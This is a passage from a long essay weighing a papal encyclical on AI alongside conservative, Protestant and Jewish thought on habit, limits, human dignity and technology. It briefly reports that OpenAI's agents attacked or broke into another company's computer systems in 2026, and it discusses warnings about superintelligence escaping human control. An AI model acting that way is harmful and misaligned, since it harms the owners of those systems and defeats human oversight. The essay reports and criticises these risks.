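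He also calls for the world to "disarm" AI (paragraph 110), a term that covers much more than autonomous weapons. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a report on the US bishops' website, connects it with the danger that AI will weaken human relationships and critical thinking as well as peace. Disarming a man takes away his power to threaten others but leaves him otherwise unharmed. Disarming AI would similarly mean keeping the technology but preventing anyone from using it to dominate others, whether an army, a state or a company that wants to lock in its customers.

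David Sacks shared some of the pope's concern about domination but worried about who would do the disarming. Tech Brew's *AI gets a papal smackdown* reports his argument that governments with sweeping powers over AI in the name of safety could use them for censorship and surveillance. Catholics should be sympathetic to this objection, since subsidiarity limits governments as well as companies. Disarmament would therefore have to include the state, which makes it harder to carry out.

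### Does Leo think the harms are inseparable from the gains?

Most of the encyclical reads as a warning about a risk. Leo acknowledges that AI offers "tangible benefits across many fields" (paragraph 99), and he describes dependence on ready-made answers as something AI *can* cause. His proposals to slow AI down and share its profits early also make sense only if people can separate the good from the harm. Otherwise, the honest advice would be to give AI up. Mowshowitz, a critic of the document, takes its most basic point to be that AI can be what people make of it, and he agrees.

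Leo goes further on the most ambitious transhumanist projects. If limits are where love grows, a technology that abolished every limit would destroy something human by succeeding. Regulation could not prevent the loss and keep the gain, because removing the limits would be both. He therefore accepts something close to the inseparability claim for these projects, but rejects it for AI as a whole.

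Leo expects the harms to follow as long as efficiency and profit are the only measures. He attributes them to this paradigm rather than to the technology, so a society that changed its priorities could keep much of the wealth. But if Growiec and Prettner are right about competition, the fastest growth may require the paradigm that Leo wants to abandon. If he accepted slower growth, he would have to explain to poorer countries how much slower it would be.

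Carney (2026), in *Pope Leo's critique of AI isn’t just for tech bros*, is more pessimistic about people than about technology. He thinks AI is merely a tool, but that people can't be trusted with it until they correct their mistaken idea of who they are. That is a demanding condition, and if most people never meet it, the harms would still occur, even though they could in theory be separated from the technology.

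### Growth and the poor

Free-market Catholics have long argued that popes underestimate how much markets help the poor. In *The Spirit of Democratic Capitalism* (1982), the American philosopher Michael Novak argued that wealth comes mainly from human creativity, that free economies give it the most room, and that enterprise trains people in virtues such as cooperation and prudence. Applied to AI, his argument challenges Leo's position by Leo's own standard, because starting a business is also a way of being more. A mother in Lagos who could use an AI model to run an export firm has more to lose from a slowdown in AI than a well-off critic in Rome does.

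Mowshowitz makes the economic part of the case without the theology. He thinks Leo treats the economy as a way to create and protect good jobs, when its purpose is to produce what people need. If an AI system can keep accounts for a tenth of the price, protecting the bookkeeper's job means every small shop in town pays more. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep little of the value they create supports this argument. Mowshowitz also says Leo is wrong that the gap between nations is widening, since global inequality has been falling for a while.

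This objection is strong as an account of the past. But the poor benefited from earlier growth largely by selling their labour, often in factories that moved to their countries because wages were low, and transformative AI might remove that route. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the encyclical's launch that AI development is concentrated in a few wealthy nations and that the world has no mechanism for sharing the gains globally. If he is right, growth alone will help the poor less reliably than it used to, and Leo has good reason to ask about distribution early. That doesn't mean he should protect existing jobs, since a country could let machines take over work such as accounting and give everyone a share in owning them.

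Some critics call the pope himself a technocrat. Mowshowitz and the policy analyst Dean Ball both think he writes like a European official who trusts institutions to manage everything. By technocracy they mean rule by experts, which Leo could support while still condemning technocracy in his own sense, the rule of efficiency.

### Is AI only an imitation?

Technologists object most to paragraph 99. Leo writes there that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence", do not feel joy or pain, and do not understand what they produce. He says a machine's so-called learning is statistical adaptation to data and involves no inner growth. Mowshowitz complains that Leo asserts all this with almost no argument, and Ball calls it "a punt of the highest order".

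In the preceding paragraph (98), Leo says that AI systems are more "cultivated" than built and that their internal representations and processes remain unknown. If nobody knows what happens inside them, it is hard to see how he can be sure that nothing there resembles understanding.

A Catholic can reply that paragraph 99 rests on the account of understanding in *Antiqua et Nova*, not on an inspection of the machines. In that account, understanding belongs to a living person with a body and a conscience, so no discovery about a model's circuits would show that the model understands, just as no study of a portrait would show that the portrait can see. This reply makes the position consistent, but Leo then needs a philosophical defence of the account. Anyone who thinks that minds are patterns of information processing will reject its starting premise.

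Leo grants that AI often surpasses people in speed and computing capacity, so its achievements do not refute him. Most of his argument would hold even if he were wrong and AI were conscious, since a bookkeeper who loses her job to a conscious machine has still lost it. The exception is his worry that AI gives lonely people the illusion of a relationship, because a machine with feelings might offer them a real one, though a strange one.

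Mowshowitz's more practical complaint is that by treating AI as a mere tool, Leo avoids the possibility that it could escape human control. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, praises him for this because it holds that the immediate threat is a "culture of power" and not a sentient supercomputer. Both conflate whether AI can feel with whether it can escape control. A system does not have to feel anything to break into a computer network, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Leo could therefore give the loss of control more attention without changing paragraph 99.

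### Olah, Camosy and the people who build AI

Olah sat beside the pope at the launch. He leads Anthropic's research into what happens inside its models, and Fortune describes him as a self-declared atheist and a billionaire. Palladium calls his presence a departure from Vatican protocol, like Leo's decision to present the encyclical himself.

In *Address by Christopher Olah*, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed commercial survival, the race to stay at the front of research, geopolitics, and pride. He said that good intentions do not remove these pressures, so the companies need informed outside critics. He asked the Church for help with the duty to the global poor, what it would mean for families to flourish alongside AI, and the nature of the models themselves.

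On the last of these he came close to contradicting his host. He said his team keeps finding mysterious and even unsettling things in the models, including evidence of introspection and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he did not know what this meant. A state can functionally mirror fear without anyone being afraid, so he did not strictly deny what Leo had written, but he left open a question that Leo had treated as settled.

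He agreed with Leo about who should choose a model's values, saying that the mathematics belongs to the scientists but the character they give a model is a matter for religion, philosophy and society at large. In his own address, Leo XIV (2026) said the Church could contribute "a wisdom concerning the human", beginning with the belief that every person is unique and irreplaceable.

The Catholic moral theologian Charles Camosy thinks Olah is far from alone. In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, Camosy (2026) grants that transhumanism has a foothold in Silicon Valley but says many people at the AI companies share the Church's vision. He met some of them in June at a Silicon Valley parish, where more than 300 people came to hear about the encyclical at nine on a Saturday morning. By his account in *America*, they included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and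 Microsoft. He reports that several religious employees were deeply apprehensive about what was happening in their companies, and that some secular ones were grateful to the pope.

People who attend a church event about an encyclical are not a random sample of the industry. KQED (2026) found Silicon Valley's leaders more sceptical on the whole, and Blake Scholl, who runs a company developing a supersonic airliner, called the encyclical a "bad take". But it has also won support outside church circles. *On AI ethics, responsible tech leaders agree with Pope Leo* (Hunter, 2026) makes a venture capitalist's case that the Vatican and Silicon Valley could agree. *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026) reports that the encyclical was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers three months after its release.

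Camosy's claim is probably true of many individuals, and it is useful to a Church that wants to persuade them. But it does less to answer Leo's main worry, which is what happens when decent people work in a system that rewards efficiency and speed. The apprehensive employees at the parish already shared the pope's aims, and they were still returning to jobs in that system.

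## The conservative argument from habit, limits and inheritance

Leo's argument about limits is stronger for someone who also believes in grace, but philosophical conservatives reach a similar worry from premises that an atheist could accept. People become what they repeatedly do, and their tools change what they do. The practices they inherit contain knowledge that nobody has written down and no planner has. A fast change of tools can therefore destroy something good before anyone has learned to describe it.

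Suppose a law firm has always had its trainees write the first draft of every letter, which a partner then heavily corrects. The firm buys an AI system that drafts better than the trainees do, and each partner saves an hour a day. Fifteen years later the partners have retired, and their successors can't tell when a letter is subtly wrong, because they never wrote bad drafts and had them corrected. Nobody weighed this loss against the hours saved, because everyone at the firm thought of drafting as just how letters got written and didn't realize it was also training.

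Few people would deny that habits shape character or that tools shape habits, though measuring how much skill people lose takes experiments. The claims about inheritance and speed are easier to dispute. If law firms had adopted the system over sixty years, some would have noticed the problem and gone back to the old way, and others could have copied them. The argument also shows only that such a loss can happen, so a conservative still has to explain why a firm should accept the certain loss of an hour a day to avoid that risk.

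### Certain losses and possible gains

Michael Oakeshott would have called the loss certain and the gain only possible. In a passage quoted in *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont’d* (Pollack 2009), he concluded that the innovator must therefore show that a change will do good on the whole. He trusted a change more if it grew out of something already present in the situation. He also preferred to fix particular defects with small remedies, and to move slowly, pausing to see the results. He might have accepted the law firm's use of AI if the firm used it to stop missing deadlines and then waited a few years to see how it worked.

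He trusted old practices because of his theory of knowledge. In *Rationalism in Politics* (1947), he distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use and which people learn by working beside someone who has it. A man who has never cooked can follow a cookbook exactly and still serve a bad dinner. The trainees learned mostly practical knowledge from the partner.

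AI complicates this theory. Older software followed written rules, so it could not capture practical knowledge. Current models learn from examples, somewhat as apprentices do, and may absorb things that lawyers know but cannot state. The knowledge would then survive the change of tools, but in a model that a company owns, and the lawyers would no longer have it.

Oakeshott's rule about the burden of proof is harder to defend, because refusing a change also causes definite losses, as when a patient dies while regulators study a new drug. In the lines that Gauthier quotes in *Oakeshott on Being a Conservative*, Oakeshott himself describes his outlook as suited to someone "acutely aware of having something to lose", and expects it to be weak or absent where the present offers little to enjoy. So it gives the mother in Lagos who wants to start an export firm much less reason for caution than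 it gives a comfortable lawyer in Boston.

Some conservatives thought conservatism should be more than a disposition. According to Chronicles' *Against Rationalistic Politics*, Irving Kristol, a founder of neoconservatism, admired Oakeshott's essay on the conservative disposition but did not like it. He thought a conservatism without religion had too little substance.

A more general objection is that every inheritance was once new, including law firms, letters and the alphabet. Socrates worried that writing would weaken people's memories. If the Greeks had rejected writing until its inventors proved its value, his argument would not have been written down for later readers. Conservatives can reply that Socrates was right, because people who write things down do remember less, and that modern readers approve of the change partly because they have never had the memory that people lost.

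Conservatives can also say that old practices have lasted a long time while societies dropped many others that failed, whereas chatbots have been in wide use for four years. This is a good reason to study a practice before discarding it. But serfdom also lasted for centuries, because the people it harmed had no power to end it. A practice's survival is better evidence of its worth if the people who lived under it could have left.

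### Whether the good can be parted from the bad

Oakeshott thought that careful people could keep the losses small. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul was much more pessimistic in *The Technological Bluff* (1988). He argued that all technical progress involves some loss, raises more and bigger problems than it solves, and has many effects nobody foresees. He also argued, more plainly than anyone else who makes the claim, that its harmful effects are inseparable from its good ones.

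Ellul called it absurd to compare technology to a knife, which can peel an apple or kill a neighbour depending on how one uses it. He argued that people adapt to the equipment they use, so the person who is supposed to choose its good uses has already been partly shaped by it. Techniques are also linked. A lawyer may decide to write her own letters, but her clients will still expect an answer within the hour if every other firm provides one.

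Sometimes the good effect causes the bad one directly. Ellul describes American methods of cleaning smoke by removing solid particles. Those particles had kept the smoke from forming acids, so removing them led to acid rain.

Acid rain is also a good reason to doubt Ellul. The United States and Europe cut their sulphur emissions steeply, the rain became much less acidic, and their economies kept growing. The harm did come from the benefit, but engineers and legislators largely separated the two within a few decades. Reason's review, *The Technological Society*, dismissed as fantasy the idea that technique has a life of its own. Samuel Matlack defends Ellul in The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, finding a message of freedom and hope in his work alongside the apparent pessimism.

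Ellul's claim is more plausible for damage to character than to the environment. Acid rain harmed forests, but it did not affect people's ability to measure the acid with the right instrument. If AI weakens lawyers' judgment, lawyers are the people best placed to notice, but they will have to rely on that weakened judgment to do so.

He also worried about people nobody would hire even at the minimum wage. He thought they were worse off than exploited workers, and that technical progress makes people unemployable before it produces enough to support them without work. Very fast growth might shorten the gap between the two, but the bookkeeper would still have to live through it.

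### The magician's bargain

C. S. Lewis (1943), in *The Abolition of Man*, accepted that most conquests of nature had probably done more good than harm, but he thought the last one, the conquest of human nature, would undo the benefits of the rest. Lewis was a Christian, but he based this argument on what he called the Tao, a basic morality that he found in many civilisations and believed to be objectively true.

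C.S. Lewis began by asking who holds the power. He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men", with nature as the instrument, a sentence that the C.S. Lewis Institute's *Chapter Three The Abolition of Man* highlights as a key quotation. He thought a generation that could determine its descendants' characters through breeding and psychology would leave them weaker, even if it also left them many machines.

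Lewis argued that teachers have always tried to shape children, but that in the past they passed on a morality they were bound by themselves. His "Conditioners" would decide what kind of conscience to produce. They could not appeal to duty, because they would also be deciding whether people should go on feeling a sense of duty. They would have only their own impulses to guide them, and everyone else would be ruled by those impulses.

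Lewis called this a magician's bargain, in which a man gives up his soul for power. People who treat a forest as raw material gain timber but lose some of their sense of the forest. When they treat themselves as raw material, nobody is left to enjoy the gain. Lewis compared them to a man who finds that a new stove halves his fuel bill and concludes that two would heat his house without any fuel.

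Ayn Rand wrote angry notes in the margins of her copy of *The Abolition of Man*, some of which Lewisiana prints. She objected that Lewis equated being human with following tradition, which would make anyone who chose her own values an artefact. Her objection is only partly fair, since Lewis let people correct the old morality from within, for example by extending to strangers a rule they already apply to neighbours. But a mother can love her children without a theory of objective value, and a Conditioner who loved her children might govern tolerably well without one. Lewis's answer was that the Conditioner would have no reason to act on that love rather than on some stronger and worse impulse.

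The AI company employees whose influence worried Leo are a little like Lewis's Conditioners, but they have far less power because users can ignore a model's advice or switch to another model. Lewis would have been reassured that Olah, who wants outsiders to help shape a model's character, is accepting a standard that his company did not make.

### What disgust is worth

Lewis considered the shock people often feel when someone treats a human being as an object "at most a warning and a symptom". Leon Kass, an American physician and philosopher, gave it more weight. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), written after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, he admitted that "revulsion is not an argument" but claimed that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom people can't fully put into words. One of his examples is incest between a father and his adult daughter, which horrifies most people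 even if both consent. They would distrust anyone whose only objection was the genetic risk of inbreeding. Kass concluded that the burden of argument falls on those who dismiss a widespread revulsion as timidity or superstition.

But disgust has often been a poor moral guide. A post on Econlib (2009) lists once-repellent things that most people now accept, including vaccination, dissection, religious toleration and interracial marriage. Hettinger's notes on *The Wisdom of Repugnance* also cite the revulsion some people have felt at seeing women or black people in charge of white men. Critics renamed Kass's idea "the yuck factor" (BioEdge, *Yelping at the yuck factor*, 2025).

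Kass's misgivings have a mixed record. In the title of an early article, listed in Contemporary Thinkers' *Assisted Reproductive Technology*, he asked whether in vitro fertilisation meant unethical experiments on the unborn. Millions of people have since been born that way, most of them healthy. But the technique also let parents choose among embryos, so he was right to expect that its use would go beyond helping infertile couples.

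In a later interview in The Aquila Report's *The Meaning of the Gosnell Trial*, Kass described repugnance as "some kind of wake-up call" that contains a germ of insight. This view is easier to defend, because people can check whether the feeling lasts as they learn more about what provokes it. Disgust at mixed marriages tends to fade in people who get to know a few mixed couples, while horror at incest does not fade as people learn more about it. But if people need to check their disgust in this way, it gives them a reason to examine a practice but not to presume that the practice is wrong.

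Disgust can also fade without having been mistaken. Kass quotes Dostoevsky's remark that man gets used to everything, and people may stop minding a change because it has changed them. A greater difficulty in applying his idea to AI is that many of the losses conservatives fear don't disgust anyone. Hardly anyone is disgusted when a law firm buys drafting software, for example.

Kass later chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, whose report *Beyond Therapy* (2003) relied much less on disgust. The council considered what might happen if healthy people used biotechnology to get better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. It was especially concerned about results that come without the activity that normally produces them. An athlete who gets faster by training can understand the improvement as his own work, whereas a drug acts on him whether or not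 he understands it. Someone who witnesses a murder and takes a pill to dull the memory may sleep better, but may also come to feel that murder is less terrible than it is.

In a related essay, "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls", Kass argued more broadly that people need limits in order to aspire to anything and that each stage of life has its own meaning, according to a 2009 summary on the blog Pirates and Revolutionaries. Leo's view of limits is similar, but it also involves grace. *Beyond Therapy* adds a rough test for which limits people need, based on whether a tool helps a person do something or does it for them. The AI model that writes a husband's apology fails this test, whereas spectacles pass.

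### "Offloading Ourselves"

M. Anthony Mills's *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis in 2023, called for a presidential council on AI modelled on Kass's. The White House did not create one. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank known mainly for defending free markets, launched its own in February 2026 with Mills in charge, as Gervasini (2026) reports in *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity*. The council's 19 members include technical experts, philosophers, legal scholars and theologians. Brian Boyd, a Catholic theologian, wrote most of the founding document, *Offloading Ourselves* (Boyd, 2026).

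Boyd states five presuppositions. The first is that "you are what you repeatedly do." The second is that human beings are dependent as well as rational, and become autonomous through their relationships. The third is that people need some vision of the good to act well, though the council does not say which vision is best. The fourth rejects transhumanism without defining human nature. The fifth is that human capacities stay much the same across history, but a technology that a whole culture adopts can become a "second nature" of habits so deep that people hardly notice them.

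Boyd contrasts how Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading abolitionist, think about the mind. In Boyd's view, Zuckerberg values knowledge as a means of getting ahead, while Douglass values it for its own sake. Zuckerberg told investors in 2025 that people without AI glasses would probably be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" compared with their colleagues and competitors, much as he would be without his contact lenses. Douglass, speaking in 1894 at a new school for the descendants of slaves, called denying people education one of the greatest crimes against human nature, because it denies them the means of freedom.

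The contrast is slightly overstated. Douglass was speaking at an industrial school, whose pupils needed to earn a living, and he too valued education as a means, in his case to freedom. A better distinction is whether the benefit lasts once the help is gone. A girl who learned to read at the school could still read if it closed, while a man who takes off his AI glasses may know no more than he did before he bought them. Zuckerberg's advantage would also disappear once everyone had the glasses, but anyone who then took them off would be at a disadvantage.

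Douglass is hard to cite in support of an argument from inheritance, because slavery was an inherited institution and he attacked it by appealing to human nature. A critic of Oakeshott in *Conservatism in Britain* argued more generally that people live by, and will even die for, the abstractions Oakeshott despised.

Boyd also offers an analogy that supports the optimists. If the computer is a bicycle for the mind, as Steve Jobs said, AI might be an e-bike, which can take a rider farther or let him coast. Boyd mentions OpenAI's "study mode", in which ChatGPT asks a student guiding questions instead of giving the answer. If the analogy holds, Ellul was wrong, and a society could keep using AI as long as people kept making an effort themselves. But a student can turn study mode off, and probably will when she is tired.

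Some of Boyd's cases support the hopeful reading. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at the University of Notre Dame, uses an app that describes her surroundings, gets practice problems from ChatGPT that her screen reader can handle, and has robots deliver her meals. Boyd welcomes this, but wonders about a society that responds to a lack of kindness by helping people need it less. That worry about society is fair, but it doesn't justify taking away her robots, because she shouldn't have to go hungry to give other people practice at being kind. Simon also says she still goes out to eat with her friends.

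Other evidence is less encouraging. Boyd cites an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude from one week. About one conversation in 60, or roughly 25,000, showed a mild form of what the researchers call disempowerment, in which the AI starts to take over a user's judgment. Potentially severe cases occurred once in every few thousand conversations. The study shows that people sometimes let the AI judge for them, but one week of data can't establish whether they later go back to judging for themselves.

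The council left human nature undefined on purpose. According to Gervasini, Boyd said at the launch that an ethics committee should not supply an understanding of human nature because "it's a task for traditions". Leaving it undefined let 19 people from different traditions agree on a text, but it also weakens their case against transhumanism. A transhumanist could accept everything in the document about habit and reply that she wants to practise being something better. The council would then have to explain what is wrong with what she wants to become.

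### Restrictions the council does not propose

In The Hastings Center's *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, the bioethicist Nancy Berlinger, who had commented on a draft of the document, praised it as thought-provoking and free of jargon. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* criticized the council's decision to stay out of regulatory debates. It argued that the document's reasoning gives grounds for limiting AI development and could easily support a ban on superintelligence. It described the council's silence on regulation as a sign of the right's split over AI.

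Kass, by contrast, endorsed a federal ban on human cloning in *Preventing a Brave New World*, his testimony to Congress. His council unanimously recommended banning the cloning of children, and split ten to seven against allowing cloning for medical research. Mills had also wanted the AI council to give policymakers "substantive and actionable advice", according to his New Atlantis essay.

The council can reasonably say that it has only just started, and that people who disagree about the answers can still agree on which questions matter. But its own argument is a reason not to wait, because if a technology becomes second nature within a generation, people who put off a decision until they understand the change will decide with habits the change has given them.

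Compact is therefore right that the reasoning supports restrictions. The argument from habit is about daily use, so it supports a ban on AI companions for children more directly than a ban on superintelligence. Boyd says a growing number of people already want to forbid such companions.

Conservatives also have a principled reason to hesitate over a national law, since the planners who would write it lack local knowledge too. Dean Ball, who calls himself both a classical liberal and a conservative, told Compact that the Industrial Revolution remade the world in ways nobody could have predicted, and that much of it "was done to people rather than by them". He thinks it ended well, but that opposing it at the time would not have been crazy. Compact replies to free-market conservatives that leaving AI companies alone also lets a few people remake the world from above.

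Some restrictions can be adopted without a national plan or a theory of human nature. The law firm could keep having its trainees write first drafts. If it did this alone, it would lose clients to faster firms, but a bar association could require the same of all its members, and change the rule if trainees turned out to learn nothing from writing the drafts.

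## Protestant, Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Confucian views

Boyd's council left the definition of human nature to the traditions, which do not agree on one. Most Protestants, Jews and Muslims think God made human beings for a purpose. Buddhists deny that anyone has a fixed self, and many Confucians think people become fully human only by living out their relationships well. Members of each tradition also disagree among themselves, sometimes more sharply than with outsiders.

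### Protestants and the worth of a person

In April 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, about 65 American evangelicals signed a statement of principles on AI, as Christianity Today reported in *The Gospel of AI* (2019). The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, organised the statement. The signers began from the belief that God made every person in his image. Walter Kim (2026), in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, explains that this claim was once provocative because the image of God served to justify the power of kings in the ancient Near East, and Genesis extended that royal dignity to everyone, including slaves.

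The Southern Baptist Convention made the idea more exact at its 2023 annual meeting. Its *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* rejects the assumption that being human depends on capacities and bases it on "divinely granted ontological status", which means what a person is rather than what she can do. By this standard, a newborn who can do almost nothing and a man losing his abilities to advanced dementia are both worth as much as a surgeon.

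A 2026 essay from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, compares people who base human status on capacities instead with some nineteenth-century theologians, who looked for God in the gaps in scientific knowledge. Faith seemed to retreat as scientists filled those gaps. People who say that no machine will ever be creative, or translate an idiom, are looking for a "humanity of the gaps" and have to keep choosing new capacities as machines improve. An atheist may ask what a person's status consists of, if not some capacity, but she has a similar problem if she believes in human equality, because whichever capacity she chooses, some people lack it.

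The 2019 signers denied that AI "will make us more or less human", but they opposed a move to "lives of pure leisure", "even if greater social wealth creates such possibilities". They believed God meant people to work and to rest in healthy proportion, and they counted as work the many unpaid ways in which people serve each other. On this view, other people would still need the bookkeeper who loses her job. She could accept a public income and still have a calling, for instance by driving her neighbours to their hospital appointments.

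Evangelicals have since paid more attention to what AI does to character. Michael Paulus of Seattle Pacific University, a reviewer of the 2019 statement, had told Christianity Today that more would need to be said about how technologies change people's understanding of themselves. The ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a later guide for churches, says that "we are discipled by our tools", meaning that tools train their users to value efficiency and convenience. In Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), Southern Baptist leaders agreed that ministers should not outsource the parts of their work that form people. These claims are compatible with the denial of 2019, because AI can make someone lazier, lonelier or less honest even though it cannot lower their status before God. Catholics can similarly say that a person keeps one kind of dignity while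 losing another.

The ERLC's researchers work through a dozen cases. In one, a pastor with a second job wants AI to draft his sermons. They advise against it even if the drafts are good, because studying the text is one of the ways God changes the preacher, but they say he may use AI after he has done the hard work himself. They approve of live translation for migrants who cannot follow an English service, though they hope the church will eventually find a leader who speaks the migrants' language. They mostly approve of an AI assistant for office tasks, but say the pastor should first ask whether a young member of the church would have learned something by helping him.

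The researchers also acknowledge that a lonely teenager prefers a chatbot because the relationship is easier than a human one. Russell Moore (2025), a columnist who led the ERLC when it published the 2019 statement, argues that real intimacy requires the tension people hope to avoid. In a piece excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *AI, Your Brain, and Faith* (2026), he takes up the journalist David Brooks's warning of a "cognitive underclass", people who let AI make reading, writing and thinking easier and eventually lose the ability to do them.

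Evangelicals have said a good deal about sermons but relatively little about who should own AI systems, so their work is more useful to pastors than to legislators. Kim does want regulation, as "a guardrail, not a brake". In The Christian Century, a magazine of the more liberal mainline churches, the column *The price of AI’s techno-religious promises* argues that workers are among the sacrifices people are making for AI.

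### How evangelicals read warnings of an AI takeover

Some evangelicals took the risk of losing control of AI seriously well before Amodei called for a slowdown. In May 2025 the ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump that they wanted AI tools to cure diseases but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Perrigo, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, shared the letter with journalists. The ministers also warned against a world in which work is no longer necessary. Yet they told Trump that the United States "must win" the AI race. They added that winning would not justify every sacrifice, but did not say what sacrifice would be too great.

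Johnnie Moore signed a firmer statement that October, when Jewish and Christian leaders met in Rome. According to Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, they drew a "collective moral red line" against building superintelligence, AI that outperforms everyone at most mental tasks, until people agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". A country observing that line could still win a race for better medical tools, but would have to meet all three conditions before building superintelligence.

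After OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems in the summer of 2026, the British newspaper Evangelicals Now asked Christian scientists and ministers about the danger for its article *AI takeover*. Gavin Merrifield, who runs the group Christians in Science, suspected that AI companies were calling for caution because their share prices looked shaky. John Wyatt thought talk of extinction was overblown but that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. The biophysicist David Watts called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on materialism. He argued that only robots could replace humanity, that robots need electricity, and that rival groups of them would probably destroy each other. His argument is not very reassuring, because people could easily die in a war between machines, and the biological weapons made with AI's help that Amodei warned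 about could kill people without any robots.

Others rely on providence, the belief that God governs history. *Is AI the end of the world?*, written by Wells for the British charity CARE, argues that Christians need not fear an AI apocalypse because the world will end only when God decides. But Wells doesn't think they can ignore the danger. In his view, it comes from sinful people, who need guardrails because they will misuse whatever they build.

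Trust in providence offers only limited comfort about AI. Even if Wells is right that AI will not end history, God has allowed plagues and wars that killed a large share of the people in their path. A Christian could be certain that humanity will survive and still have good reason to fear for her grandchildren. *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people who trust in providence now also know that good choices help people live longer. Believing that God has numbered one's days is compatible with taking precautions, such as medication for high blood pressure.

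*AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026) describes a sermon in which Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, placed AI in the end times of the Book of Revelation and warned that "AI wants to be God". Hutchinson says his congregation is more anxious about AI than about anything else in his 50 years of preaching, and that predictions of doom lead people to conclude that the Bible must be right. This belief could make them more alert, but someone who thinks God has foretold a disaster may see little point in a law to prevent it.

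In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, Russell Moore (2026) thinks Christians should not dismiss warnings about AI because they dislike the people who give them. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, the blogger religionprof (2026) worries less that AI will rebel than that people will treat something they made as divine. The two dangers can reinforce each other, since people who revere a system are less likely to switch it off.

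*God, Humanity and AI*, an article from the Seventh-day Adventist Church, asks secular critics of AI, "If we reject imago Dei [the image of God], why prioritise humans at all?" Some optimists regard loyalty to the human species as tribalism, and evangelicals can answer that humans are made in God's image. A secular critic could reply that she cares about people because they can suffer and love, but she would then have to extend the same concern to a machine that could do both.

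### Two Adams and a day of rest

Joseph Soloveitchik, the leading thinker of Modern Orthodox Judaism in twentieth-century America, thought God wanted people to master nature. Genesis describes the creation of human beings twice, and in *The Lonely Man of Faith* (1965) he read the two accounts as describing two sides of every person. In the first, God tells Adam to fill the earth and subdue it. This Adam builds hospitals and cures diseases, and he gains dignity by doing so, because there is little dignity in dying helplessly of a plague. In the second, God forms Adam from dust and puts him in a garden to look after it. This Adam is lonely, gives up part of himself to gain a companion, and wants to know why the world exists.

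Soloveitchik could therefore have welcomed much of what Amodei hopes for, but he feared that the first Adam would succeed so well that he would stop understanding the second. A man who takes up prayer because he read on an app that it lowers blood pressure has turned even his faith into a technique. Greater wealth would not cause this, but it would make it easier to live as if the first Adam were the whole person.

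Abraham Joshua Heschel, a rabbi who left Warsaw weeks before Germany invaded Poland in 1939, presented the Sabbath in *The Sabbath* (1951) as a way to gain some independence from technology without renouncing it. For one day in seven, people stop producing and live as though their work were finished. He believed that the weekdays exist for the sake of the Sabbath, and he rejected the ancient defence of it as a rest that makes people work better afterwards.

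AI raises the question of whether the Sabbath limits production or only the people who produce. The ancient rabbis debated a similar question. The school of Shammai held that a Jew may not spread a net on Friday if it will catch fish on the Sabbath. The school of Hillel allowed it if the net was set before sunset, and later law followed Hillel. Under that rule, an accountant could assign bookkeeping to AI agents on Friday afternoon and find it finished on Saturday night.

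In the 1970s, Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority on Jewish law, ruled that electric timers were acceptable for lights on the Sabbath. He objected to their general use because whole factories could then run on the Sabbath, and he could think of no greater insult to the day.

The choice between the two rules could have a large economic effect. In the simple growth model described earlier, an economy whose machines yield 50 cents on the dollar grows by 10 percent a year. If the machines stood idle one day in seven and wore out at the same rate, growth would fall to about 7.9 percent. After 30 years, output would be nearly 10 times its starting level instead of 17 times. If only people rested and machines did all the work, the Sabbath would not reduce output, though Feinstein would say that a day on which the factories keep running is hardly a Sabbath. A Sabbath for people alone is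 a rare example of a limit that reduces output less as AI improves.

Jews have long fitted machines into a sacred schedule set by Jewish law. David Zvi Kalman, who now writes about AI and Jewish thought, traced part of that history in his 2019 dissertation, *Unequal Hours*, which covers how Jews responded to timekeeping technology from biblical times to the twentieth century.

Jews also have old stories about artificial people. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer, and tells him to return to dust. A chatbot would pass Rabbi Zeira's test because it can answer. Around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked whether such a creature could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He decided that it could not, because the Bible's law of murder protects only someone who was formed inside another human being. Since this rule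 is about origins, it would exclude an AI system however well it talked, but it does not settle whether the system feels anything.

Many Jewish thinkers are less anxious than Baptists about improving the body. The 2019 evangelical signers rejected using AI in medicine as a means of "improving, changing, or completing human beings". A rabbinic story expresses nearly the opposite view. A Roman governor asks Rabbi Akiva whether God's works or human works are finer. Akiva sets out ears of wheat and loaves of bread and says the loaves are finer. He is defending circumcision by arguing that God left people something to complete. The story doesn't justify every enhancement, but it makes "God did not make us that way" a poor objection on its own.

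### The Muslim idea of a created disposition

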